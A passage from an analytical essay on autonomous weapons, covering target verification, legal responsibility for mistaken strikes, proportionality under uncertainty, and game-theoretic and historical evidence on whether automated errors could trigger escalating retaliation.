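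Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed level of certainty, because the level should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a misidentification. This resembles the earlier rule for setting a firing threshold by how bad each of the two errors would be, and Haque's objection to pure balancing applies to both.

An autonomous weapon has to perform some of this verification itself, because nobody has seen the individual target when the weapon is activated. How well it does this depends partly on what it looks for. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy drone circles over an area, searches for the signals of hostile air-defence radars and dives at one that matches its library. It recognizes a radar by its emissions, the same feature that puts the radar in the target category. A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 bomb recognizes vehicles in camera images from features it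 has learned. These features are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and a truck with a similar outline may share them.

### Honest and reasonable mistakes

Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible when its forces kill civilians because of a mistake of fact, meaning a false belief about what they were attacking. Under European human rights law, an honest but mistaken belief can excuse the person who fired if there were good reasons for it. The leading case is *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, because they believed the three were about to detonate a car bomb. The three were unarmed and had no detonator. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed this, but still found the United Kingdom responsible because the authorities had planned the operation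 badly and presented unproven assessments to the soldiers as certain.

The same court ruled on the case of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people. *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief* (Milanovic and Shah, 2023) advised the court on how human rights law and the laws of war should treat mistakes of fact. In July 2025 the court found that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. It still held Russia responsible, partly because nobody had taken measures to ensure that military targets were accurately identified.

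The law on self-defence may leave less room for error. In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice called the requirement of necessity "strict and objective", which suggests that a reasonable belief in an attack is not enough. In *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021), Sen and Ahmad propose strict liability, which would make a state responsible for a mistaken use of force in self-defence however careful it had been. In a student thesis on the same shootdown, Regojo Montero argues that reasonable mistakes should reduce the compensation a state owes, but he considers Iran's mistake negligent and inexcusable.

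Under strict liability for automated weapons, victims' families would not have to prove what a secret program had calculated or what the weapon's crew believed, and the owner would have a financial reason to reduce false alarms. But a careful state would be treated like a careless one, a problem that Regojo Montero's proposal partly corrects.

Criminal guilt is a separate question because it depends on what an individual knew or intended. Hathaway and Khan (2024) show in *“Mistakes” in War* that an attack described as a mistake can still be a war crime. Several international courts have accepted recklessness as sufficient intent, though not consistently. After American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 service members but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime. Hathaway, who alone wrote the article's reform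 proposals, argues that punishing individuals will not fix faulty systems and that states should be required to correct the causes of recurring errors.

Software has no honest or dishonest beliefs, so a court applying these rules would have to ask whether people had good reason to rely on it. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the state stays responsible through the commander who authorizes the weapon's use, and that the law on mistakes was unclear before artificial intelligence. *McCann* suggests that a court might examine what the weapon crew's superiors knew. If a Patriot crew reasonably trusts a label that its superiors knew from tests was unreliable, and they didn't tell the crew, the fault lies mainly with the superiors.

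### Ninety percent sure

Suppose a commander is 90 percent sure that a house contains an enemy command post with a staff of six. If she is wrong, a family of six lives there. A bomb would kill everyone inside and, she expects, four neighbours. Suppose, for illustration, that destroying a real command post would justify at most five civilian deaths.

If she treats the target as certain, the attack passes, because four is less than five. If she discounts the advantage by 10 percent, it justifies only 4.5 deaths, and the attack still passes. But the discount covers only half of the uncertainty. There is also a 10 percent chance that the six people inside are civilians, which adds 0.6 expected deaths. The full comparison is

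neighbours killed + (1 − p) × people inside ≤ p × civilian deaths the advantage would justify

where p is the probability that the house is a command post. With p = 0.9, the left side is 4.6 and the right side 4.5, so the attack fails. She would need to be about 91 percent sure.

The argument for calculating this way rests on the protocol's wording, which refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage. An advantage that may not exist is worth less than a certain one. Planners already allow for the chance that a bomb will miss, so it would be odd to ignore the chance that its target is the wrong house.

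The objection is that the law contains no such formula. Targeting proportionality applies only to attacks directed at military objectives, as Sari stresses, so the commander must first decide what the target is. On this view, the duty to verify and the doubt rule already cover uncertainty about the target's identity. Once she has satisfied them, she may weigh the attack as one on a command post, and discounting the advantage as well would count the same doubt twice. The formula could also make bad attacks look acceptable. If the command post were important enough to justify 50 civilian deaths, the attack would pass even if p were only 30 percent, when the house is probably a family home.

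The objection is a strong reason not to use the formula *instead of* verification, but a weaker reason not to use it afterwards. A commander who has met the required level of certainty still has a 10 percent chance of killing a family, and the protocol's wording does not require her to treat that chance as zero. However, no court appears to require the calculation, and the 90 percent and the five deaths are both rough estimates, so a margin of 0.1 expected deaths is too small to base a decision on.

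### Hostile intent inferred from an approach

Crews often fire in self-defence before anyone has attacked them. The American rules of engagement allow this if a unit faces hostile intent, which they define as the threat of imminent force. A unit can't question an aircraft's crew, so it infers intent from behaviour, such as flying straight towards a ship, ignoring radio calls or switching on a targeting radar.

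Flying towards the coast is, on its own, weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose 1 percent of aircraft near the coastal battery are hostile, and that all hostile aircraft but only half of the harmless ones fly towards the coast. An approaching aircraft then has about a 2 percent chance of being hostile. If hostile aircraft never answer the radio and one in ten harmless aircraft also fails to answer, the chance rises to about 17 percent for an approaching aircraft that stays silent, provided the two signs are independent. That would be high enough for the battery set to count a missed threat as nine times as bad as a mistaken shot, but far too low to meet Norway's standard.

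Waiting to fire can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles into the US frigate Stark, killing 37 sailors, after the crew failed to treat its approach as an attack. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down. Both crews had to interpret an approaching aircraft, and a rule permissive enough to save the Stark might well lead a crew to shoot down an airliner.

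During a war, the duty to verify targets applies even to shots fired in self-defence, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". With an automated battery, engineers and officers decide what will count as hostile intent before they know which aircraft will come, by choosing settings such as a minimum speed or a zone that no aircraft may enter.

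### Whether software can judge proportionality

The ICRC holds that only people, not machines, may decide whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, its user must judge beforehand every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is realistic only under tight limits, so the ICRC wants such weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only in places without civilians.

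Sari replies that the user can't finish the proportionality judgment at activation, because the expected civilian harm depends on which radar the weapon later selects and who is near it. If only people may make the judgment, and they must make it before a target exists, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC itself does not accept. He finds nothing in the protocol that reserves every step to people. In his view, a machine may perform a step if it can do so well enough, but the duty to take feasible precautions may require a person where a person can feasibly do it better.

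The two positions are closer in practice than in principle. Sari notes that nearly everyone agrees proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present systems can't make the contextual judgments it requires. He describes three options for a weapon that has found a target: send the information to a person, assess proportionality itself, or break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk. The third option requires the least sophisticated software, but it would make the weapon useless in many places. It also comes close to the ICRC's demand to keep these weapons away from civilians.

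A program can apply a limit set by people, such as no more than two expected civilian deaths, but the right limit changes with the military situation. Destroying a bridge may bring a large military advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and almost none once the column has crossed. A program that kept the old limit would then give the wrong answer even if it counted the civilians perfectly.

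Decision-support software only informs commanders, but Geairon (2026) argues that it shapes what they can foresee, compare and justify. If a program estimates the deaths inside a building but not the deaths at a nearby hospital whose ventilators will lose power, the commander may never weigh the hospital deaths. The ICRC counts such indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable.

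## How one mistaken attack could start a chain of retaliation

Premise 3 is that if the coastal battery shoots down a neighbouring country's passenger plane, the neighbour's government will think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. Premise 4 is that automation will make the exchange faster or larger. Simple models can show what would have to be true for one mistake to grow into a war, but only real crises and war games can show whether governments behave that way.

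Retaliation is harm that one side inflicts in response to earlier harm. A conflict escalates when it grows in violence or extent, and the escalation is accidental when it results from an act the responsible leaders did not intend. Retaliation does not always escalate a conflict, because the response can be smaller than the original harm.

A country may also attack pre-emptively because it fears the next strike. Suppose the battery fires at the neighbour's bomber and misses. Nobody is hurt, so there is little to retaliate for, but the neighbour may take the launch for the start of a war and attack before more missiles come. An apology and compensation might settle a grievance over the airliner, but they would do little to remove the fear of another strike.

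### Two countries that copy each other

Game theorists study exchanges of this kind with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect, which here means to hold fire or strike. A player always scores higher in a single round by striking, but both players score higher if they both hold fire than if they both strike. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held tournaments in which computer programs played this game. If both programs cooperated, they earned 3 points each, and if both defected, they earned 1 each. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. The winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

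Suppose two countries both follow tit-for-tat and one of them strikes by mistake:

| Round | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| 2 | Strikes by mistake | Holds fire |
| 3 | Holds fire | Strikes |
| 4 | Strikes | Holds fire |
| 5 | Holds fire | Strikes |

Apart from the one mistake, each country strikes only in answer to a strike, yet the exchange never ends by itself. Another mistake may stop it, if a country that meant to strike fails to, or make it worse, so that both strike in every round. If each move goes wrong with probability e, then

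chance that a country holds fire in round t = 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2e)^t

This falls towards one half however small e is. With an error rate of 1 percent, it reaches 75 percent after about 34 rounds, and with 0.1 percent after about 346, so more accurate machines delay the decline but don't prevent it. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low error rates. The players' average score drops from 3 points a round to 2.25, which is as low as that of two players who choose at random, according to *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas*.

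Errors also reduce cooperation among more varied players. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, reran the 63 programs from 1980. Without errors, tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the reruns. When they gave each move a 1 percent chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat lost first place. They concede that this test is a little unfair, because many of the original programmers would have built in error correction if they had known to expect errors.

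### What forgiveness would require

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares several ways to cope with mistakes. One is a generous version of tit-for-tat, which leaves some strikes unanswered. If each country ignores one strike in three at random, a mistaken strike leads to two more on average, and with an error rate of 1 percent the countries hold fire about 97 percent of the time.

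Too much generosity would invite attacks. Under Axelrod's scoring, a country that strikes on purpose gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3), but if the other side retaliates, it loses 3 in the next (0 instead of 3). If g is the share of strikes that go unanswered, a deliberate strike brings no net gain on average as long as 3 × (1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be as high as one third. This fits Molander's finding that a player can be somewhat generous without risking exploitation.

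A programmed rule could use a random draw to ignore one strike in three. A government would find this much harder, because it would have to leave a real attack unanswered without knowing whether it was a mistake, and then explain that decision to the victims' families. The calculation also treats each strike as a small loss in a long relationship, but a strike that destroyed most of a country's air force might leave no later rounds in which to recover the lost points.

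In a contrite version of tit for tat, the country that struck by mistake accepts one retaliatory strike without responding, so the exchange ends after two strikes. Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well when the other players have not adapted to errors, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster when the other players have adapted.

A country can be contrite only if it knows it made a mistake before the other side retaliates. The Pentagon took nearly three weeks to admit that its 2021 strike in Kabul had killed an aid worker and not a bomber. Software may never detect its mistake. Scharre points out that the Patriot system lacks the sensors to recognize that it has shot down a friendly aircraft, so a person would have to report the error to the system before a contrite rule could work. Contrition also fails if the victim blames the wrong country. If Iran did not lay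 the mine that damaged an American frigate in 1988, it had nothing to be contrite about when the US Navy destroyed its oil platforms in retaliation.

Another option is to retaliate only after two strikes in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (2026) describes this rule, tit-for-two-tats, as much more forgiving than tit-for-tat when errors occur, but still resistant to exploitation. It copes well with independent errors, but an automated weapon's errors may not be independent. Scharre thinks it entirely possible that the failures behind the Tornado shootdown would have recurred if enough aircraft had passed and nobody had been able to stop the battery. If the same software flaw caused a weapon to shoot down two airliners in one afternoon, the attacks would look deliberate, and the rule would permit retaliation.

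### Replies that grow or shrink

Every strike in these games is the same size, so they can show a chain continuing but not growing. A second model allows for growth. Suppose each side perceives m times the harm that the other side did, and answers with r times what it perceives:

harm of the next act = m × r × harm of the last act

Starting from a harm of 1, the product of m and r determines what happens:

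| m × r | Harm of the ninth act | Total after nine acts | Total if the exchange never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 9 | No limit |
| 1.4 | 14.8 | 49 | No limit |

When m × r is below 1, the total harm approaches 1 / (1 − m × r) times the harm of the first act. At 0.8, each reply does less harm than the last, and the total approaches five times the original harm. At 1.4, the ninth act is about 15 times as harmful as the first.

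Both governments can believe they are showing restraint while the exchange grows. If each answers with only 90 percent of the harm it perceives, but perceives 1.5 times the real harm, each reply does 1.35 times the harm of the attack before it. One side's restraint can end an exchange even if the other side escalates. If one country does 1.4 times the harm it suffers and its rival does 0.6 times, each pair of replies multiplies the harm by 0.84, so the exchange dies out, although the total may reach 15 times the original harm.

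In this model, overkill makes every later act larger but does not affect whether the exchange grows or shrinks. If the battery's mistake does twice as much harm, each reply does twice as much harm too. Overkill could matter more in practice, because governments often don't retaliate for small harms and are more likely to feel obliged to respond to a larger mistake.

Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003), in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, measured this kind of growth in the laboratory. In six pairs, people took turns pressing on each other's fingers through a device that recorded the force. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither person knew what the other had been told. The force still grew in every pair, by an average of 38 percent a turn over eight turns.

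A follow-up experiment with 12 people working alone suggests why. When they tried to reproduce a force by pressing on their own finger, they pressed too hard. They were much more accurate when they used a joystick that controlled a motor. According to the researchers, the brain predicts the effect of one's own movement and partly cancels the sensation, so a force feels about half as strong when people produce it themselves.

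The experiment shows that two sides can both aim for an equal reply and still escalate. It can't be used to estimate m for governments, which do not feel their own missiles land. The joystick result even counts against a direct comparison, because a missile launcher is more like a joystick than a finger. A government might still misjudge harm for other reasons, such as knowing more about its own dead than the enemy's. Scientific American's *How Conflicts Escalate* reports University of Chicago research in which people retaliated against selfishness more strongly than they rewarded generosity, even when the slight was illusory. That research also concerns individuals, and a cabinet with advisers and several days to think may behave differently.

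### Attacking for fear of being attacked

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational sides could end up in a war that neither wanted because each feared that the other would strike first out of fear. His example is a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot out of fear.

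The version in his book, *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1980), gives each side a probability P of attacking when it should not. One possible reason is that somebody launches the force by mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and a war that both start at once is worth 0. A successful surprise attack is worth h, and suffering one is worth −h. A side whose rival would attack only by mistake then compares

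value of holding fire = (1 − P) − P × h

value of attacking = (1 − P) × h

and holding fire is better as long as P is less than 1 − h. If h is 0.5, peace survives any chance of a mistaken attack below 50 percent. If h is 0.9, the limit is 10 percent.

Schelling found that fear does not multiply between sides that calculate this way. Below the limit, each knows that the other has no reason to attack, so neither has anything to fear except mistakes. Above it, at least one side prefers to attack, and the other, knowing this, attacks too. Automated weapons could therefore endanger peace even if they made no more mistakes than people do. If they made surprise attacks more likely to succeed, they would raise h and so lower the rate of mistakes that peace can withstand. Schelling concludes that a country may gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying to improve the enemy's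 warning system.

The result changes if the two sides act from nervousness instead of calculation. Each side then becomes more likely to fire as the other's chance of firing rises. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of firing when calm and adds half of the other side's chance to that. Both settle at 2 percent. If each adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 10 percent, and if each adds all of it, the chance keeps rising until one side fires.

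Engineers can program an air-defence battery to fire on weaker evidence whenever the neighbour's forces go on alert, much as a nervous crew might. This rule is sensible, since an unknown aircraft is then more likely to be hostile. But if the neighbour's batteries have the same rule, each side's precautions make the other more likely to attack by mistake.

Schelling was writing about all-out surprise attacks, and a battery that mistakenly shoots down one aircraft has done something much smaller. In his model, a single mistake matters only if the victim takes it as the start of a larger attack or as a sign that more mistakes will follow.

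### Speed and rules set in advance

Automation can change how long each reply takes, and the effect depends on whether the replies are growing. Suppose m × r is 1.4 and leaders need an hour to understand what is happening and stop it. If each reply takes a day, they can intervene before the first one. If each takes ten minutes, six replies will happen in that hour, and the sixth will be about 7.5 times as harmful as the original mistake. If m × r is 0.8, faster replies only end the exchange sooner, and the total harm, including the original mistake, stays below five times the harm of that mistake.

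Automated retaliation rules fix the size of a reply before anyone knows the circumstances of the attack. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which countries guard their borders with drone fleets and write their "red lines" into the software. Leaders tighten these rules during negotiations to look tough. The rules are narrow at first but order excessive counterattacks, so one border violation triggers an automated reply that crosses a more serious red line on the other side. Leaders who want to stop the exchange then look weak at home. The scenario is a hypothetical route to human extinction that illustrates how retaliation could escalate, but it isn't evidence that any country would build such a system.

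In the perception-and-response model, this scenario means setting r well above 1. A government could instead program a reply of half the perceived harm, and the software would keep to that limit even when angry ministers might exceed it. Automation therefore makes the reply more predictable, but whether the reply is also larger depends on the people who write the rule.

### Two systems that nobody has tested together

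Rules that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one country's drones fly to the border whenever a radar on the other side switches on, and the other country's radars switch on whenever drones approach. Each military tested its own rule and found it reasonable, but one stray drone could trigger both. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16 and the pilot attacked the radar.

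Scharre compares this danger with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 percent within minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, the crash began when an automated program completed a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices collapsed. No firm could have tested this combination beforehand because competitors keep their programs secret from one another, and armies have even stronger reasons to do so.

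The cause of the crash is disputed. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader in London with manipulating the market, and an official at another regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent research suggests that several causes acted together. Scharre concludes only that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If manipulation did contribute, the crash also suggests that an enemy who can predict how a weapon will react can provoke it on purpose.

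Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, exchanges used them more than 1,000 times. Scharre notes that war has no arbiter who could pause the fighting, so armed forces would have to build in their own ways of stopping.

The comparison with trading programs is imperfect because they can respond to each other within a fraction of a second, while most weapons take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than an hour to cover 200 kilometres, which may give the two sides time to talk by telephone. But a ballistic missile travelling at 2 kilometres a second covers that distance in 100 seconds, and an automated system could retaliate before the missile lands.

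### What could stop the exchange

Patriot and Aegis fire at objects that approach them. Two such batteries on opposite sides of a border could not sustain an exchange of attacks by themselves, because neither can strike the other's country. After the coastal battery destroys an airliner, someone in the neighbour's government has to order retaliation, unless that government has also automated its offensive weapons. Premise 4 is therefore weakest for the defensive systems that best fit premise 1, and stronger for armed drones that patrol near each other.

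The growth also stops when both sides have used up their forces, but not before. If each side can do 20 units of harm in total and m × r is 1.4, both have nothing left by the ninth act. A cap on how much a weapon may fire would therefore have to be far below its full stock to do much good.

Leaders can usually wait before they retaliate. Waiting gives the other side time to discover its mistake, which it must do before it can show contrition. Waiting is safest for a country whose forces would survive another attack, because it loses little by not striking first. A government that expects to lose its missiles within the hour has much less reason to wait.

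Finally, people might respond more mildly to an attack if a machine may have caused it. Suppose a government would answer a deliberate attack with r = 1 and an accident with r = 0.25. If it thinks the two explanations are equally likely and averages the two values, r is about 0.63. With m at 1.4, the product is then 0.88 and the exchange dies out. If the government were certain the attack was deliberate, the product would be 1.4.

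A government has to judge intent from what it can observe. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, study the same problem in a prisoner's dilemma where some moves are accidents. A government can consider the other side's record, since a single shot after ten quiet years looks more like an accident than the third shot in a week. It can also consider how common accidents are. If accidental and deliberate shots are equally common, the chance that a given shot was an accident is 50 percent. If automation triples the number of accidents and changes nothing else, that chance rises to 75 percent, so there are more incidents but each is less alarming.

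But automation might also tempt a government to attack on purpose and blame the software. Scharre describes the same difficulty with the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. Soviet officers who saw signs of an American missile launch could have used it to ask, but a denial would have been worthless, because the United States would also have denied a real attack. A government that blames a machine is more convincing if it also does something a deliberate attacker would be reluctant to do, such as handing over the battery's launch records or switching off every battery of the same type.

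## What cases and experiments show about retaliation

According to premise 3, a government that loses an aircraft to another country's mistake will think the attack was deliberate and will retaliate. In the best-known real case, the government thought the attack was deliberate but did not retaliate.

### Iran after Flight 655

After the Vincennes destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, American officials first announced that the ship had shot down an Iranian F-14, then admitted within hours that the aircraft was an airliner. President Reagan expressed regret the same day but called the shootdown a proper defensive action. Iran rejected this explanation and told the UN Security Council that the attack was deliberate.

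Iran did not openly attack American forces in response. About two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its eight-year war with Iraq. By then it was losing ground to Iraq, and the US Navy had sunk or crippled several of its vessels that April. Some historians think Iran's leaders saw the loss of the airliner as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war in earnest. If so, believing the attack was deliberate made them less willing to fight, the opposite of what premise 3 implies. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

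Covert retaliation is harder to rule out. In March 1989 a pipe bomb destroyed a van in San Diego while the wife of the Vincennes's captain was driving it. She escaped unhurt, and the case remains unsolved. Some people have suspected Iran of ordering the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 as revenge, although a court convicted a Libyan intelligence officer.

### A false alarm, a stray missile and a lost drone

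On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false, though he later said he had been no more than half sure. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radars detected nothing. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from clouds. The Americans knew nothing about the alarm, and the incident became public only in the 1990s.

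Here a machine gave a false warning of an attack, and a person had to judge whether it was real. Petrov in effect allowed for the base rate, since an American first strike was very unlikely on any given night, even with tensions high after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 less than four weeks earlier. But we can't tell from this case whether his judgment prevented a war, because his superiors might also have waited for the radars to confirm an attack before acting.

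On 9 March 2022, an Indian missile flew out of northern India and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the border. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force tracked it and announced the intrusion the next day. India admitted on 11 March that it had fired the missile by accident during maintenance, and it later dismissed three air force officers.

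Pakistan had no explanation from India for about two days. Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile in reply but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. It probably helped that a country is unlikely to start a war with a single unarmed missile. Software programmed to retaliate against any missile from India would have fired within minutes, long before India gave its explanation.

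The American decision of June 2019 is often told alongside these cases, although the attack was deliberate. Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, and announced that it had done so on purpose because the drone had entered its airspace. The United States denied that the drone had. President Trump suggested that somebody "loose and stupid" in Iran had made a mistake. By his own account, he called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes beforehand, after hearing that they would kill about 150 people. Trump proposed an accident even though Iran had claimed the attack, which reverses premise 3 and suggests that a leader who wants to avoid a war may find it useful to believe an attack was accidental.

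Trump also stressed that nobody had been in the drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) gives this as the reason the shootdown did not lead to a wider war. This probably mattered, but in his own account Trump gave at least as much weight to the people the strikes would have killed.

### Mistakes since 2024

Russian air defences hit an Azerbaijan Airlines passenger plane on 25 December 2024, while Ukrainian drones were attacking the area around Grozny. The plane crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. Within days, Azerbaijan's president said that Russia had hit it unintentionally, but he was angry, mainly because Russian officials had tried to hide what happened. Relations deteriorated during 2025, partly because Russia would not admit the mistake and partly over other disputes. President Putin did not acknowledge until October that Russian missiles had exploded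 near the plane. Azerbaijan, which is much weaker than Russia, did not retaliate militarily.

When Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, governments disagreed about whether it was an accident. Belarus, Russia's ally, said that jamming had sent drones off course, and Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister replied that it was not. Poland therefore read the incursion as deliberate, as premise 3 predicts, but it responded defensively. It asked its NATO allies for formal consultations, NATO sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern flank, and nobody attacked Russia in response.

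The largest errors of 2026 are of little use for testing the premise. Kuwait is an American ally, so the United States had no wish to retaliate for the loss of three American F-15Es. Missiles hit the school at Minab on the first day of a war in which Iran was already shooting back, so it is very hard to tell which Iranian attacks, if any, were retaliation for that strike.

### Two errors that did lead to attacks

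On the night of 4 August 1964, the crews of two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, thought torpedo boats were approaching and fired at radar contacts for hours. Torpedo boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier. The commander on the scene soon warned that freak weather effects on the radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam anyway, and Congress then authorised him to use force in the region. Historians now generally agree there was no attack that night.

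Premise 3 starts with the victim of a mistaken shot, so it leaves out this path. In the Gulf of Tonkin, the side that misread its own sensors also retaliated. The equivalent for the coastal battery would be a crew that reports an attack by the neighbour when the aircraft overhead are all harmless, and a government that bombs the neighbour in response.

The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 250 men. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, many Americans blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war about ten weeks later. An American study in 1976 found that a fire inside the ship was the more likely cause, but the cause is still disputed. If that study is right, the United States mistook an accident for an attack and went to war, which is consistent with premise 3.

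In both cases, leaders or the public had other reasons to fight, so the error may have affected only the timing. The cases still complicate a common claim. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that there are no known cases of accidental war, and that accidents have often raised tensions but have not led to escalation. The claim is defensible, but it covers less than it seems to because it excludes intentional responses to errors, such as the air strikes Johnson ordered in response to a false alarm.

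### How much a quiet record proves

Suppose historians knew of ten serious errors between hostile states, none of which led to war. The true chance of war could still be as high as 26 percent per error (the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval). With 100 such errors, the limit would be about 3 percent, but historians do not have a list of 100 comparable cases.

The list of known errors is also a biased sample. Governments can hide an error that ends quietly, as the Soviet Union hid the false alarm of 1983, but they can't hide a war. This makes the average error look more dangerous than it was. The opposite bias arises when an error that helps to start a war is recorded as an enemy attack, as the Gulf of Tonkin incident and the sinking of the Maine were for years.

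Crews mostly fire at harmless aircraft when they already expect an attack, so many of these errors happen during wars. American and Iranian forces were fighting on the morning of the Flight 655 shootdown. Such cases can show whether an error escalates a war, but not whether it can start one. The Indian missile is better evidence of whether an error can start a war, because India and Pakistan were hostile but at peace, and both had nuclear weapons.

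Errors might also start a war through fear rather than anger, the danger Schelling modelled. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Reiter (1995) examined all wars between states since 1816 and found only three that began because one side expected an imminent attack and struck first: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. He argues that the political drawbacks of attacking first usually restrain leaders.

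Reiter's count is good evidence that fear of attack rarely causes a war by itself. It does not cover retaliation for a lost airliner, which is a response to something that has already happened. And the restraint he describes depends on leaders having time to think about the political costs. If automated weapons left them only minutes, the historical record would be a weaker guide. (One of his three rare cases also killed millions of people.)

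### A war game with automated forces

Researchers can use war games to study crises that have not happened. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, reports a game in which players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much these systems did on their own, and they used the settings to signal resolve, much as a government might put troops on alert. During the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

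This war game is the most direct evidence for premise 4's claim about speed, but it is limited, and RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that such an escalation is possible but not how likely it is. To show that automation caused the escalation, RAND would have needed other players to face the same crisis with forces under human control. A war game's designers also decide how quickly the simulated weapons act, so their rules may have produced part of the result.

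A player who hands control to the machine signals to the enemy that an attack will meet an immediate response. This may deter a deliberate attack, but it also removes the pause in which someone could recognise an accidental one. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. That would weaken the contrite strategy, which works only if the other side notices that the country at fault is holding fire.

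### When the loss is only a machine

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) made the kind of comparison that the RAND game lacked. He gave national security professionals a crisis in which a rival shot down an American military aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others, but the scenario was otherwise the same. He then checked the findings with survey experiments on military officers.

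*The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that no team proposed retaliatory strikes after losing a drone, while every team chose retaliation after losing a crewed aircraft. He had expected a difference because losing a drone gives leaders less need to weaken the rival or protect their reputation, and makes them less angry. Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It publicly ignored the loss of a drone that Turkey shot down in October, but after Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet in November, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

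These results suggest that the escalation model's r, the size of the reply relative to the perceived harm, is close to zero when nobody dies. If the coastal battery destroys a neighbour's surveillance drone by mistake, the neighbour will probably do little. The games give no reason to expect the same restraint if the battery destroys an airliner.

They also do not show that people forgive machines, because the rival in the scenario attacked on purpose and the scenario varied whether the victim, not the attacker, had a crew. A missile fired by faulty software kills the people on board just as one fired by an officer does.

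Drones may also cause more incidents, because leaders send them where they would not risk a crew. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard and expects more frequent but mostly milder conflicts. The net effect depends on how many more shootdowns there are and how much less often they lead to retaliation. Suppose crewed flights lead to 10 shootdowns, half of which bring retaliatory strikes, and drone flights lead to 40 shootdowns, a tenth of which do. There would then be retaliation in five cases with crewed aircraft and four with drones, so the extra shootdowns would cancel most of the benefit of the lower retaliation rate.

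### An accident blamed on an automated weapon

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which an automated weapon kills people by mistake. In the game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. Small boats of China's maritime militia were crowding an American carrier group. In the first round, the teams had to recommend whether a new AI-enabled ship defence should fire by itself, fire only with human approval, or stay off.

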